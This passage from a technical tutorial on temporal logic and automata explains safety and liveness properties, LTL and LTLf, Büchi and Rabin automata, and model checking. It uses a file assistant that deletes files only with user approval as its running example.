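The liveness part is P ∪ P_safeᶜ, which simplifies to P_live ∪ P_safeᶜ. It is larger than P_live because it also contains every trace that violates P_safe. For example, it contains r d r r r…, which P_live excludes because the assistant ignores its user forever after deleting a file without approval. Both sets are liveness properties whose intersection with P_safe is P, so the decomposition is not unique. The formula gives the weakest liveness part. P_live is more useful for reporting an assistant's failures, because a trace that neglects requests after an unapproved deletion still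 violates it.

*Total correctness*, a standard example from program verification, means that a program started on valid input stops with the right result. *Recognizing safety and liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1987) splits it into a safety property, *partial correctness*, which means that the program never stops with a wrong result, and a liveness property, termination. Termination alone admits runs that stop with a wrong result, but partial correctness excludes them.

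The closure can be stricter than the written safety rule. Suppose the rules are "never delete anything" and "every approval is later followed by a deletion". The first is a safety property and the second is a liveness property, but together they allow no approvals. A single a is therefore a bad prefix, even though each rule alone would allow it. This does not happen with P_safe and P_live, because every prefix that P_safe allows can be extended to a trace that satisfies both. In the terms of *Checking Properties within Fairness and Behavior Abstractions*, P_live is a *relative liveness property* of P_safe, meaning that the traces satisfying both are dense within P_safe.

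A less expected result in the 1985 paper is that, if S has at least two states, every specification is also the intersection of two liveness properties. Let L_w be the set of traces that from some point on contain only w, and L_r the corresponding set for r. Both are dense and they have no trace in common, so

P_safe = (P_safe ∪ L_w) ∩ (P_safe ∪ L_r).

Each of the two unions contains a dense set and is therefore a liveness property, so even a pure safety property can be written as the intersection of two liveness properties. The proof requires a model with only infinite traces. The model in *Journey Beyond Full Abstraction* (2018) also includes finite traces, and every dense property in it contains every finite trace, so no two dense properties are disjoint.

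### Two methods of proof

Separating safety from liveness is useful partly because the two kinds of property need different proofs. The standard way to prove a safety property is to find an *inductive invariant*, a condition that holds at the start and that every possible step preserves. If the condition also rules out violations, the system can never commit one.

Suppose the assistant's program has a variable called *ok*, which starts as "no". The program sets *ok* to "yes" when the user approves a deletion and to "no" when a request comes, and it deletes files only while *ok* is "yes". The condition to prove is that whenever *ok* is "yes", an approval is in effect.

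- At the start, *ok* is "no", so the condition holds.
- An approval sets *ok* to "yes", and that approval is now standing.
- A new request cancels the standing approval, but it also sets *ok* to "no".
- Waiting and deleting change neither *ok* nor the standing approval.

The condition therefore always holds, and since the program deletes only while *ok* is "yes", every deletion has an approval.

The condition "no unapproved deletion has happened so far" is too weak to use on its own. It allows a situation in which *ok* is "yes" although nobody has approved anything, and from there the next step could violate P_safe. The program never reaches that situation, but proving this requires the stronger condition. Finding a strong enough condition is often the hard part. Rival proves that one always exists if the system satisfies the safety property, because the set of all finite traces the system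 can produce is itself strong enough. But that set may be very hard to describe.

To prove liveness, we also need a measure that decreases at every step until the good thing happens, and that cannot decrease forever. Rival uses such a measure to prove that his array-summing program terminates. The measure starts at 3n + 6 for n numbers, or 306 for 100 numbers, and reaches 0 when the program exits.

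Suppose the file assistant waits up to eight steps for approval and then declines, and no new request can come until it is back in w. Let k be the number of waiting steps left.

| Situation | Measure |
|---|---|
| r, with k waiting steps left | k + 2 |
| a | 2 |
| d | 1 |
| w | 0 |

Each step before the return to w lowers the measure by at least 1. A request starts with k = 8 and measure 10, so the assistant is back in w after at most ten steps. If the assistant never declined, a step from r to r could leave the measure unchanged, and proving P_live would require assuming that the user eventually answers.

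Alpern and Schneider's 1987 paper proves this match between properties and methods for specifications that a deterministic Büchi automaton (a type of finite machine that reads infinite traces) can recognise. Safety properties of this kind need only an invariance argument. Liveness properties also need a decreasing measure, and the invariance argument establishes what holds at each stage as the measure decreases.

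### Deadlines

P_live allows any finite delay. An assistant that returns to waiting a billion steps after a request satisfies it, so a user who has seen only the first million steps has no proof that anything is wrong. Rival gives the example of a program that has not returned. The user can stop it or keep waiting, but no amount of waiting will show that it runs forever.

We can add a deadline by letting P₁₀ be the set of traces in which every r has a w among the next ten states. A trace violates P₁₀ once an r is followed by ten states without a w. Those states end a bad prefix, so P₁₀ is a safety property, and a monitor can report the violation at that moment. We can also prove P₁₀ with an inductive invariant, by adding a counter of the steps since the last w and showing that it never gets too high. The assistant that gives up after eight steps satisfies P₁₀.

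For any number n, let Pₙ be the property that every request gets its w within n steps. Every Pₙ is contained in P_live, but some traces in P_live are in no Pₙ. For example, if the first request stays open for one step, the second for two, the third for three, and so on, every request gets its w, but the delays eventually exceed any fixed n. The union of all the Pₙ requires only that each trace have some deadline that all its requests meet. This union is also a liveness property, because any finite sequence followed by w w w… meets some deadline. So a union of infinitely many safety properties need not be a safety property.

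A specific number also has to suit the situation. Ten steps may take a second or a day, depending on the step length. A user who approves a deletion on the tenth step is too late, because P₁₀ requires the assistant to be back in w by then. Using "eventually" avoids choosing a number, which helps when nobody knows how fast the system or its user will be, but it guarantees the user nothing by any particular day.

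### What "safety" does not mean

"Safety" here is a technical term about when violations become visible, and a safety property need not concern harm. Pavlovic and Seidel give the example of an elevator that may come only to floors where someone has called it. This is a safety property, although an unwanted stop hurts nobody. "The first state is w" and "the first state is not w" are both safety properties too, so we cannot use the definition to decide which of two opposite requirements is desirable.

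*Formalizing the Safety, Security, and Functional Properties of Agentic AI Systems* (Allegrini, Shreekumar and Celik, 2025) uses "safety" in both senses. It introduces safety as preventing unintended or harmful consequences, such as an incorrect trade that causes a large loss. Its example of a safety property is that an agent must not invest a user's money before another agent has calculated the risk. The other safety properties it lists for the coordinating agent also mostly concern the order of steps. Agents can follow that order and still lose the money if they calculate the risk badly.

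Preventing harm may also require liveness properties. For example, an assistant that discovers it has deleted the wrong file should restore it. The requirement that every wrongful deletion is eventually followed by a restoration is a liveness property, and an assistant that never restores anything can violate it while satisfying every rule about what it must not do. If the backup expires after 30 days, "eventually" is too weak to protect the user. The rule then needs a deadline, which makes it a safety property in the technical sense as well as the everyday one.

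## Writing specifications in temporal logic

P_safe contains infinitely many traces, and each of them is infinitely long, so nobody can write the set out as a list. To pass it to a colleague or a verification tool, we need a finite description and an exact rule for which traces fit it. A logic provides both. The description is a formula φ, the rule defines when a trace satisfies φ, and together they pick out a set of traces, which *LTLf+ and PPLTL+* (2024) denotes by [φ]:

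[φ] = {σ ∈ S^ω : σ ⊨ φ}.

The most common choice is linear temporal logic (LTL), which Pnueli introduced to computer science in 1977. *Infinite Trace Objectives with Finite Trace Techniques* (Weinhuber, Prokop et al., 2026) lists robot missions, compliance rules for business processes and reinforcement learning among LTL's current uses.

### Syntax and satisfaction

The grammar of LTL has five cases:

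φ ::= p | ¬φ | φ ∨ φ | X φ | φ U φ

Here p is any proposition, X means "next" and U means "until". *Logics and Algorithms for Hyperproperties* (Finkbeiner, 2025) uses "and" where this grammar uses "or". Either works, because φ ∧ ψ abbreviates ¬(¬φ ∨ ¬ψ). Similarly, φ → ψ abbreviates ¬φ ∨ ψ.

A formula is true or false at a position of a trace. For σ = s₀s₁s₂…, the notation σ, i ⊨ φ means that φ holds at position i.

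- σ, i ⊨ p if p is true in s_i.
- σ, i ⊨ ¬φ if φ does not hold at i.
- σ, i ⊨ φ ∨ ψ if φ or ψ (or both) holds at i.
- σ, i ⊨ X φ if φ holds at i + 1.
- σ, i ⊨ φ U ψ if there is some k ≥ i such that ψ holds at k, and φ holds at every j with i ≤ j < k.

A trace satisfies φ if φ holds at position 0. Each clause of the definition reduces the truth of a formula to the truth of its parts, so the recursion always ends at propositions.

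In the last clause, ψ must become true at some point, which may be the present one, and φ need not hold at that point. Definitions of "until" vary on these details. *Temporal Logic Can Be More Expressive* (Wolper, 1983) uses U for a weaker operator that allows ψ never to become true. *A Proof of Kamp's theorem* (Rabinovich, 2014) uses an "until" that starts after the present moment. A formula copied from one paper into a tool that follows another paper's definition can therefore change meaning.

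Three more operators are abbreviations:

- *eventually*: F φ is true U φ, so φ holds now or later;
- *always*: G φ is ¬F ¬φ, so φ holds now and at every later position;
- *weak until*: φ W ψ is (φ U ψ) ∨ G φ, so φ holds until ψ does, or forever if ψ never comes.

### The file assistant in LTL

We can use w, r, a and d as propositions, each true exactly in the state of that name. The two specifications are then

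P_safe: (¬d W a) ∧ G(r → (¬d W a))

P_live: G(r → F w).

The first part of the safety formula forbids deletions from the start of the trace until the first approval. The second part forbids them again from each request until the next approval. Both parts are necessary. The trace d w w w… contains no request, so only the first part excludes it, while a r d w w w… satisfies the first part but violates the second.

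The table evaluates the formulas on r a d w w w…, from the smallest parts upwards.

| Formula | Position 0 (r) | Position 1 (a) | Position 2 (d) | Position 3 onwards (w) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ¬d | true | true | false | true |
| ¬d U a | true | true | false | false |
| G ¬d | false | false | false | true |
| ¬d W a | true | true | false | true |
| r → (¬d W a) | true | true | true | true |
| G(r → (¬d W a)) | true | true | true | true |
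| F w | true | true | true | true |
| r → F w | true | true | true | true |
| G(r → F w) | true | true | true | true |

At position 0, ¬d U a holds because there is an a at position 1 and no d before it. At position 1 it holds with k = i. At position 2 there is a d and no later a, so ¬d W a fails, but the safety formula does not require it there because position 2 is neither the start of the trace nor a request. Both parts of the safety formula and the liveness formula are true at position 0, so the trace is in P. On r d w w w…, by contrast, ¬d W a is false at position 0 because the trace has a d and no a.

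If labels can contain several propositions, an approval may first become true at the same position as the deletion, and the formula also determines whether that approval comes in time. The formula ¬d W a accepts it, because ¬d has to hold only before the position of the a. The formula ¬d W (a ∧ ¬d) requires the approval to come strictly before the deletion.

Replacing W with U in the first part of the safety formula would require every trace to contain an approval, so w w w… would no longer satisfy it. Replacing W with U in the second part would require every request to receive an approval, which only the user can give. Weinhuber and colleagues distinguish F and U, which require something to happen within a finite time, from G and W, which hold unless a violation occurs within a finite time. A formula therefore defines a safety property if its negations apply only to propositions and its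 temporal operators are all X, G or W. The formula for P_safe meets these conditions once we write r → … as ¬r ∨ …. The conditions are sufficient but not necessary. For example, F d ∨ G ¬d contains an F but is true of every trace, so it defines S^ω, which is a safety property.

The only temporal operator needed to express the deadline itself is X. For example, P₁₀ requires w to hold in at least one of the ten states after each request. It is written G(r → (X w ∨ XX w ∨ … )), with ten alternatives in the inner bracket.

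Barke and Murali (2026), in *Agents as Software*, collect similar rules for agents built on language models and propose a logic for each. One of their LTL rules, which is close to P_safe, forbids an agent from deleting a resource unless it has already gained ownership of it in the same session. For a single resource this is ¬delete W owns. Another is that nobody uses a capability after it is revoked, or G(revoke → G ¬use). They use regular expressions for the rule that every "acquire" needs a "release" before the next "acquire", although for one resource G(acquire → X(¬acquire U release)) also expresses it. LTL propositions contain no variables, so a system with a thousand resources needs a thousand copies of each such formula.

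The clause for propositions assumes that p has a definite truth value in each state. Barke and Murali point out that with agents, a fallible model may have to decide that value, for instance by judging whether some food is rotten. If the model misjudges the food, a checker can apply every other clause correctly and still reach the wrong verdict.

### The trace as a structure

The symbol ⊨ comes from ordinary logic, where a formula is true or false in a *structure*, which is a collection of objects and an interpretation of the formula's symbols. For example, ∀x ∃y (x < y) is true in the natural numbers and false in the numbers from 0 to 9.

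For LTL, the trace is the structure. De Giacomo and Vardi, in *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces*, work this out for finite traces. The objects are the positions, < is their order in time, and each proposition becomes a predicate that is true of the positions where the proposition holds. Infinite traces work the same way, with all the natural numbers as positions. Each temporal operator then turns into quantifiers over positions, and the formula for P_live becomes

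∀x (r(x) → ∃y (x ≤ y ∧ w(y))).

This is the original definition of P_live in other notation. (The original asked for a strictly later position, but a state cannot be both r and w, so the difference disappears.)

The standard notions of logic become relations between sets of traces:

- φ is *valid* if every trace satisfies it: [φ] = S^ω.
- φ is *satisfiable* if some trace satisfies it: [φ] ≠ ∅.
- φ *entails* ψ if every trace that satisfies φ satisfies ψ: [φ] ⊆ [ψ].

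One specification entails another exactly when it is at least as strict. An algorithm that decides satisfiability can also decide validity and entailment, because φ is valid exactly when ¬φ is unsatisfiable, and φ entails ψ exactly when φ ∧ ¬ψ is unsatisfiable.

Such an algorithm can expose consequences that the writer of a specification overlooked. For example, the earlier rules "never delete anything" and "every approval is later followed by a deletion" together forbid approvals. In LTL, G ¬d ∧ G(a → F d) entails G ¬a. A tool can establish this by finding that no trace satisfies G ¬d ∧ G(a → F d) ∧ F a.

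Wolper reports Sistla and Clarke's result that LTL satisfiability is PSPACE-complete. Deciding it needs memory only polynomial in the length of the formula, but no known algorithm guarantees polynomial running time. Realisability is much harder, with a doubly exponential worst case. Wolper also describes a *small model property*. If a formula of length l is satisfiable, then some structure with at most kˡ states satisfies it, for a fixed number k. Each state in Wolper's structures has exactly one successor, so a trace through finitely many states must eventually return to an earlier state and repeat the same cycle forever. Every satisfiable LTL formula therefore has a satisfying trace that ends in a repeating cycle.

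### Sets that no formula defines

Most sets of traces have no LTL formula, because there are uncountably many sets of traces but only countably many formulas. We can construct a set Q that has no formula. A formula is a finite string of symbols from a finite alphabet, so we can list all formulas as φ₀, φ₁, φ₂, …, with shorter ones first. Let τₙ be the trace with a d at position n and w everywhere else, and let Q be the set of all τₙ that do not satisfy φₙ. For every n, τₙ belongs to exactly one of Q and [φₙ], so no LTL formula defines Q.

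This argument applies to every language whose expressions are finite strings, not just LTL, and nobody would want to impose Q on an assistant anyway. A more serious problem is that LTL also cannot express some sets that people can describe in a few words and might want. Wolper's example is the requirement that p holds at every even position (0, 2, 4 and so on), with nothing required at odd positions. Such a rule could require a program to check some condition at every second step, while allowing checks in between.

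An obvious attempt is

p ∧ G(p → X ¬p) ∧ G(¬p → X p).

It fails because it forces p to alternate. The trace on which p always holds meets the requirement but violates the formula.

Wolper proves that no temporal logic formula expresses the requirement. Let ρᵢ be the trace on which p is false at position i and true everywhere else. The requirement holds on ρᵢ if i is odd and fails if i is even. Wolper shows that a formula with n occurrences of X has the same truth value on all the traces ρᵢ with i > n. The formula therefore has the same truth value on ρₙ₊₁ and ρₙ₊₂, although exactly one of them meets the requirement.

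The proof proceeds by induction on the formula.

- A proposition: p is true at position 0 of every ρᵢ with i > n.
- "Not" and "or": if the parts have constant truth values, so does the whole.
- X φ: removing the first state turns ρᵢ into ρᵢ₋₁. Since φ has only n − 1 occurrences of X and i − 1 > n − 1, its value on ρᵢ₋₁ does not depend on i.
- φ U ψ: moving along ρᵢ, we pass through ρᵢ, ρᵢ₋₁, …, ρₙ₊₁ before reaching ρₙ. By the induction hypothesis, φ has the same value on all of these down to ρₙ₊₁, and so does ψ. Starting further back only adds more positions of the same kind, so the result is the same as on ρₙ₊₁.

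We can get around the problem by recording more in the state. If a proposition q is true at exactly the even positions, G(q → p) expresses the requirement, and the LTL formula q ∧ G(q → X ¬q) ∧ G(¬q → X q) forces q to behave this way. Wolper considers building this into the logic by allowing formulas of the form "there is some q such that …". Deciding satisfiability then becomes *nonelementary*, meaning no fixed tower of exponentials bounds the time it takes. He instead adds operators defined by simple grammars, which can express the even-position rule and leave satisfiability PSPACE-complete. Regular expressions can also describe the rule, as "p, then anything" repeated forever, and so can a finite automaton that tracks whether the position is even. De Giacomo and Vardi mention two industrial specification languages that extend LTL with regular expressions, Intel's ForSpec and the PSL standard.

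LTL also cannot express the union of all the Pₙ, in which each trace has some deadline that all its requests meet. Suppose a formula φ defined it. Then

G(r → F w) ∧ ¬φ

would define the traces on which every request is followed by a w but the delays exceed every bound. Such traces exist, since the delays can keep growing, so the formula would be satisfiable, even if we add that exactly one of w, r, a and d holds at each step. By the small model property, it would be satisfied by a trace that ends in a repeating cycle. But on such a trace no request within the cycle waits longer than one turn of the cycle, and only finitely many requests come before it, so the delays have a bound after all. This contradiction rules out φ. LTL can express each fixed deadline, and it can express "eventually", but it has no formula for the promise in between.

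### Kamp's theorem

Hans Kamp proved in his 1968 doctoral thesis that LTL can define exactly the same sets of traces as first-order logic over positions. Formulas of that logic can quantify over positions ("for every x", "there is a y"), compare positions with <, and specify which propositions hold at them. They cannot quantify over *sets* of positions, which Wolper's even-position rule requires. The rule is that there is a set that contains position 0 and exactly one of any two successive positions, and p holds at every position in it.

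Kamp's own version, as Rabinovich states it, concerns a logic with both "until" and its mirror image "since", S, which refers to the past. With S, P_safe has a shorter formula:

G(d → (¬r S a)).

With the past operator "since", the rule can be written as "whenever a deletion happens, there has been an approval, and no request has come since". This is closer to the English than the LTL formula, which has to look forward from each request instead of back from each deletion. In 1980 Gabbay, Pnueli, Shelah and Stavi proved that, on traces indexed by the natural numbers, "until" alone can express any formula that depends only on the present and the future. A specification is evaluated at position 0, where there is no past, so LTL can express the same specifications without "since", though less conveniently.

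First-order logic can be far more concise than temporal logic. Rabinovich notes that, for any fixed tower of exponentials, some first-order formulas have only temporal equivalents that exceed that length. Satisfiability is correspondingly harder to test. Wolper contrasts PSPACE for LTL with nonelementary complexity for the first-order theory. He also objects to the name "expressively complete", which the 1980 paper gave to LTL because of Kamp's result. The name does seem odd for a logic that cannot express a rule about every second step.

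### Finite traces

If all the runs of interest end, we can apply the same LTL formulas to finite traces. De Giacomo and Vardi examined this logic, LTLf, in 2013. In LTLf, the formula φ U ψ requires ψ to hold at or before the last position, and X φ requires a next position to exist.

Some equivalences that hold on infinite traces fail on finite ones. For example, ¬X w and X ¬w are equivalent on an infinite trace, but at the last position of a finite trace, ¬X w is true and X ¬w is false, because there is no next state. Weinhuber and colleagues therefore include a second, weak "next", which is also true when no next position exists. The formula G X true, meaning that every position has a successor, is valid on infinite traces and unsatisfiable on finite ones.

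Combinations of "always" (G) and "eventually" (F) change more in meaning when traces are finite. On infinite traces, G F p means that p holds infinitely often, and F G p means that p holds from some point on. The endless alternation w r w r… satisfies G F w but not F G w. On a finite trace, both formulas mean only that p holds at the last position. G F p requires F p at the last position, where no later positions remain, so p must hold there. If it does, every earlier position also has a later p. F G p also requires p at the last position, and that position alone is enough to satisfy "from some point on". If G F w is taken from a server specification and applied to the log of a session that has ended, any session whose final state is w will pass, however it behaved before.

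The formula for P_live, G(r → F w), still has a useful meaning on finite traces because an "if" separates its "always" from its "eventually". It means that every request is followed by a w before the trace ends. Of the finished sessions r a d w and r a, only the first satisfies it.

Many tasks for robots and learning agents do end, so LTLf suits them. According to *Do It for HER* (Olivieri, Gianola and colleagues, 2026), most current work on specifying reinforcement learning tasks in logic uses it. In the paper's example, a warehouse robot must pick up a box and then deliver it, which we can write as F(picked ∧ F delivered). Somebody still has to program the test for *picked*, which may depend on the robot's coordinates and the box's ID and weight. The paper uses an extension of LTLf in which first-order formulas replace the propositions, so the specification itself can contain conditions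 such as "weight < 10".

LTLf can also serve as a building block for infinite traces. The logic LTLf+ puts a quantifier over prefixes in front of an LTLf formula, which must then hold on every non-empty prefix, on at least one, on infinitely many, or on all but finitely many. For P_safe, the quantifier is "every prefix". P_live becomes "infinitely many prefixes satisfy G(r → F w)". If this holds, every request lies inside one of those prefixes and gets its w there. Conversely, if every request gets a w, then either w occurs infinitely often and each prefix that ends in w qualifies, or the requests stop and every long enough prefix qualifies. "Every prefix" would be too strict for P_live, since it would reject any trace as soon as a request arrived. Combined with "and", "or" and "not", these formulas can express everything that LTL can. Weinhuber and colleagues give the first general translation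 from LTL into LTLf+. The aim is to use automata for finite traces, which are much easier to handle than those for infinite traces.

### Possible futures

An LTL formula describes a single trace, in which each moment has one future. *Branching-time* logics such as CTL instead treat the future as a tree, with a branch for each way events could continue. Their formulas combine the temporal operators with "on all branches" (A) and "on some branch" (E). For instance, the CTL formula AG EF w means that, whatever happens, the assistant can always return to waiting, even if it never does.

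De Giacomo and Vardi describe the same limit on linear-time logic in a planning problem. LTL can express that if an action happens, its precondition held just before, but not that the action is possible whenever the precondition holds, because a trace records only what happened. For example, a trace in which the user never approves anything does not show whether the user could have.

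## Automata that recognise acceptable traces

LTL formulas are convenient for people to write, but most verification algorithms first translate them into finite automata. A *finite automaton* is a machine that reads a trace one state at a time and is always in one of finitely many internal states, which we call *modes* to distinguish them from the states of the trace. It has one or more starting modes, a table of possible next modes for each mode and each state it can read, and an acceptance rule. The sequence of modes it passes through is a *run*. The automaton accepts a trace if at least one of its runs on that trace meets the acceptance rule, and it *recognises* the set of traces it accepts. An automaton is *deterministic* if it has only one starting mode and exactly one next mode for each mode and state, so that each trace has exactly one run.

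### Machines for the file assistant

To check P_safe while reading a trace, we only need to know whether an approval is valid, meaning that the user has approved a deletion and no request has come since. Three modes are enough:

- *not valid*, the starting mode: a leads to *valid*, d leads to *violated*, and w and r change nothing;
- *valid*: r leads back to *not valid*, and w, a and d change nothing;
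- *violated*: the automaton stays here whatever it reads.

The automaton accepts a trace if it never enters *violated*. Aminof and colleagues call this a *safety automaton* and note that every safety property expressible in LTL has one.

P_live needs a different acceptance rule, because no finite prefix can show a violation. Its automaton has two modes, *closed* and *open*, and starts in *closed*. Reading r leads to *open*, reading w leads to *closed*, and a and d leave the mode unchanged. The automaton accepts a trace if it is in *closed* infinitely often. If every request is followed by a w, either requests keep coming and the automaton keeps returning to *closed*, or they stop and it eventually stays there. If some request is never followed by a w, the automaton stays in *open* from then on.

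An automaton with this kind of rule is a *Büchi automaton*, named after the mathematician Julius Richard Büchi, who introduced it in 1962. Some of its modes are *accepting*, and a run meets the rule if it visits accepting modes infinitely often. In *An Automata-Theoretic Approach to Linear Temporal Logic*, Vardi pictures a green light that is on whenever the automaton is in an accepting mode. For a finite trace, the light must be on at the end. An infinite trace has no end, so the light must come on infinitely many times.

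We can run both automata at once by pairing their modes. This gives 3 × 2 = 6 pairs, but after an unapproved deletion it no longer matters whether a request is open, so we can merge the two pairs that contain *violated*. The result is a deterministic Büchi automaton for P with five modes:

| Mode | w | r | a | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: not valid, closed (start, accepting) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| 2: not valid, open | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
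| 3: valid, closed (accepting) | 3 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 4: valid, open | 3 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| 5: violated | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

On r a d w w w…, the run is 1, 2, 4, 4, 3, 3, 3, …. It stays in mode 3, which is accepting, so the automaton accepts the trace. On r a a a…, the run is 1, 2, 4, 4, 4, …. It never returns to an accepting mode, so the automaton rejects the trace.

Pairing modes does not always work for Büchi automata. Kupferman, in *Automata Theory and Model Checking*, gives an example with two automata that each alternate between an accepting and a non-accepting mode, but out of step. Each visits its accepting mode infinitely often, but they are never both in an accepting mode, so the paired automaton accepts nothing. Using two copies of the paired automaton solves this. A run stays in one copy until the first automaton reaches an accepting mode, then stays in the other copy until the second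 automaton does, and so on. The run is accepting if it switches copies infinitely often. If the original automata have n₁ and n₂ modes, the result has 2n₁n₂. The file assistant doesn't need the second copy, because the automaton for P_safe is in an accepting mode at every step unless it has found a violation.

### Omega-regular sets

A set of traces is *omega-regular* if some Büchi automaton recognises it. Unions, intersections and complements of omega-regular sets are also omega-regular. Every LTL formula has an equivalent Büchi automaton, so every set that LTL can define is omega-regular.

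Some automata have no equivalent LTL formula. No LTL formula expresses Wolper's requirement that p hold at every even position, but an automaton needs only three modes for it. It starts in *even*, alternates between *even* and *odd*, and moves permanently to *failed* if it reads a state without p while in *even*. The automaton can count steps in a cycle, which LTL cannot do. Wolper proves that, for any m ≥ 2, LTL cannot express the requirement that p hold at every mth position, whereas an automaton needs only m + 1 modes. Such a rule could reserve every tenth step for a backup program by requiring the assistant to be in w at that step. According to Finkbeiner, LTL extended with quantifiers over propositions ("there is some q such that …") can express every omega-regular set.

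If S is finite, the counting argument used for LTL formulas also shows that most sets of traces are not omega-regular. Some of these sets would make sensible specifications. For example, if each approval should cover only one deletion and the user may give several approvals in advance, then at every point in the trace there must have been at least as many approvals as deletions.

No Büchi automaton recognises this set. If one did, it would accept the trace with j approvals, then j deletions, then w forever, for every number j. Take an accepting run for each j. There are finitely many modes, so for some i < j the runs for i and j are in the same mode just after their approvals. Follow the run for i through its i approvals, then switch to the run for j for its j deletions and everything after. This gives an accepting run on a trace with more deletions than approvals.

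A program could check the rule with an ordinary counter, but a finite automaton cannot store a number that can grow without limit. If at most 100 unused approvals count at a time, 102 modes are enough, one for each number from 0 to 100 and one for violations.

### Deterministic and nondeterministic automata

All the automata for the file assistant so far are deterministic. The requirement that requests eventually stop, F G ¬r in LTL, has no deterministic Büchi automaton, but it has a nondeterministic one with two modes. The automaton starts in *before*, where it can stay whatever it reads, and can also move to *after* when it reads a state other than r. In *after*, the only accepting mode, it stays until it reads r, at which point it has no next mode. If requests stop, one run moves to *after* once the last request has passed and stays there. If requests never stop, every run that moves to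 *after* ends at the next r, and the run that stays in *before* never visits an accepting mode.

Vardi uses sequences of 0s and 1s to prove that a deterministic Büchi automaton cannot do this. To adapt the argument to requests, suppose D is a deterministic Büchi automaton for F G ¬r. It accepts w w w…, so it reaches an accepting mode after some number of w's. Inserting an r at that point and continuing with w w w… gives a trace with only one request, so D accepts it too and reaches an accepting mode again after the r. Another r can then be inserted there. Because D is deterministic, each insertion leaves the run up to that point unchanged. Repeating this forever produces a trace with infinitely many requests on which D visits accepting modes infinitely often, so D accepts the trace although it is not in the set.

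The opposite requirement, that requests never stop, does have a deterministic Büchi automaton. It has an accepting mode for when the latest state was r and a non-accepting mode for when it was not. Swapping which mode is accepting does not give an automaton for F G ¬r because, as Kupferman points out with a similar example, a run can visit both modes infinitely often. The trace r w r w… does this, so both versions accept it.

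Nondeterminism is harmless if we can search a complete model, because the search can try every choice. It is a problem when an agent has to act before the rest of the trace is known. Whether to move to *after* now depends on whether more requests will come, which neither the agent nor the automaton can tell. Algorithms that construct strategies, compute probabilities or attach rewards to modes therefore usually need a deterministic automaton, or one that is nearly deterministic. There are three common options:

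- A *Rabin automaton* has a list of pairs (L, U), where L and U are sets of modes. A run is accepting if, for at least one pair, it visits L infinitely often and U only finitely often. For F G ¬r, we can reuse the two modes that record whether the latest state was r, with "no" in L and "yes" in U. Robert McNaughton proved in 1966 that every Büchi automaton has an equivalent deterministic Rabin automaton.
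- A *parity automaton* has a number on each mode, and a run is accepting if the largest number that occurs infinitely often is even. For F G ¬r, we number the same two modes 0 for "no" and 1 for "yes". Deterministic parity automata can also recognise every omega-regular set.
- A *limit-deterministic automaton* is a Büchi automaton in which every run is deterministic once it has reached an accepting mode. The automaton with *before* and *after* is an example. Every omega-regular set has an automaton of this type, and suitably constructed ones are enough to compute the highest probability of satisfying a specification in an MDP. For games against an adversary, they are not enough in general.

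### Searching a model for violations

*Model checking* means deciding whether every trace of a finite model satisfies a specification. The automata-based method that Vardi developed with Wolper in the 1980s looks for a trace that the model can produce and that lies outside the specification. For a formula φ, it has four steps:

1. Negate φ.
2. Build a Büchi automaton for ¬φ, which accepts exactly the traces that violate φ.
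3. Combine this automaton with the model, so that the result accepts exactly the model's own violating traces.
4. Search the result for an accepting mode that is reachable from the start and lies on a cycle.

If the search finds such a mode, the path to it followed by endless repetition of the cycle is a counterexample. If it finds none, the model satisfies φ. The search cannot miss a violation, because there are only finitely many modes, so an accepting run must visit some accepting mode more than once, and the part of the run between two such visits is a cycle. Every model that violates φ therefore has a counterexample that a tool can print in finite form.

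Vardi notes that negating φ before building the automaton adds only one symbol to the formula, whereas building an automaton for φ and then complementing it would make the overall growth in size doubly exponential.

One model of the file assistant starts in w and has the transitions w→w, w→r, r→r, r→a, a→d and d→w. We can check P_safe on this model with the three-mode automaton, without looking for cycles. When the two run together, the automaton can be in *not valid* while the model is in w or r, and in *valid* while the model is in a, d or w. The automaton never reaches *violated*, so the model satisfies P_safe.

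For P_live, the negated formula is F(r ∧ G ¬w), meaning that some request has no w after it. A Büchi automaton for this formula starts in the mode *watching*, where it can read anything and stay. When it reads r, it can also move to *unanswered*, its accepting mode, where it can read anything except w. The next table shows the automaton combined with the model. Each entry gives the latest state and the automaton's mode after reading it.

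| Now | Possible next |
|---|---|
| w, watching (start) | w, watching; r, watching; r, unanswered |
| r, watching | r, watching; r, unanswered; a, watching |
| a, watching | d, watching |
| d, watching | w, watching |
| r, unanswered (accepting) | r, unanswered; a, unanswered |
| a, unanswered (accepting) | d, unanswered |
| d, unanswered (accepting) | none |

The only cycle through an accepting entry is the step from "r, unanswered" to itself. This cycle can be reached from the start in one step, so the search returns the counterexample w r r r…, in which the user makes a request and never approves anything.

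This counterexample remains even if we add r→w to let the assistant decline, because the step r→r is still there. The model has to limit how often that step can happen. For an assistant that waits at most eight steps and then declines, we can replace r with nine copies, one for each number of waiting steps left from 8 to 0. Every cycle in the new model passes through w, so the search finds no violation. We can also keep the old model and check the weaker formula G(r → F a) → G(r → F w), which assumes the user eventually approves. The old model satisfies it because every approval leads to a deletion and then to w.

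### What the computations cost

The following worst-case figures come from Vardi. The notation O(n) means at most a constant times n.

| Task | Worst-case cost |
|---|---|
| Turn an LTL formula of length n into a Büchi automaton | 2^O(n) modes |
| Turn a Büchi automaton with k modes into a deterministic Rabin automaton | 2^O(k log k) modes |
| Check a model of size m against a formula of length n | time m · 2^O(n) |
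| Decide whether a formula of length n is realisable | time doubly exponential in n |

For a fixed model, checking is PSPACE-complete in the length of the formula, like satisfiability. The memory stays polynomial because the algorithm can generate modes as it needs them and then discard them, so it never stores the whole automaton. Vardi reports that researchers consider the exponential running time reasonable because specifications are usually short. The size of the model is often a greater obstacle, since a program with 30 yes-or-no variables can have 2³⁰ states, more than a billion.

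Making an automaton deterministic can greatly increase the number of modes it needs, because it may have to record every possibility that a nondeterministic automaton could choose between. Suppose we want to accept the finite sessions in which the tenth state from the end is an approval. A nondeterministic automaton can do this with 11 modes by choosing an approval and checking that exactly nine more states follow. A deterministic automaton has to record which of the last ten states were approvals, because the session could end at any state, which takes at least 2¹⁰ = 1,024 modes.

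Synthesis, the construction of a strategy from a specification, involves translating a formula into a Büchi automaton and then making that automaton deterministic. Each step can cause exponential growth, and Vardi cites a proof that the resulting doubly exponential time is essentially unavoidable. For specifications built from LTLf formulas, Aminof and colleagues cite experiments in which making the automaton deterministic often caused only polynomial growth. For the rule patterns of DECLARE, a language for describing business processes, the size of the deterministic automata is polynomial in the length of the formula.

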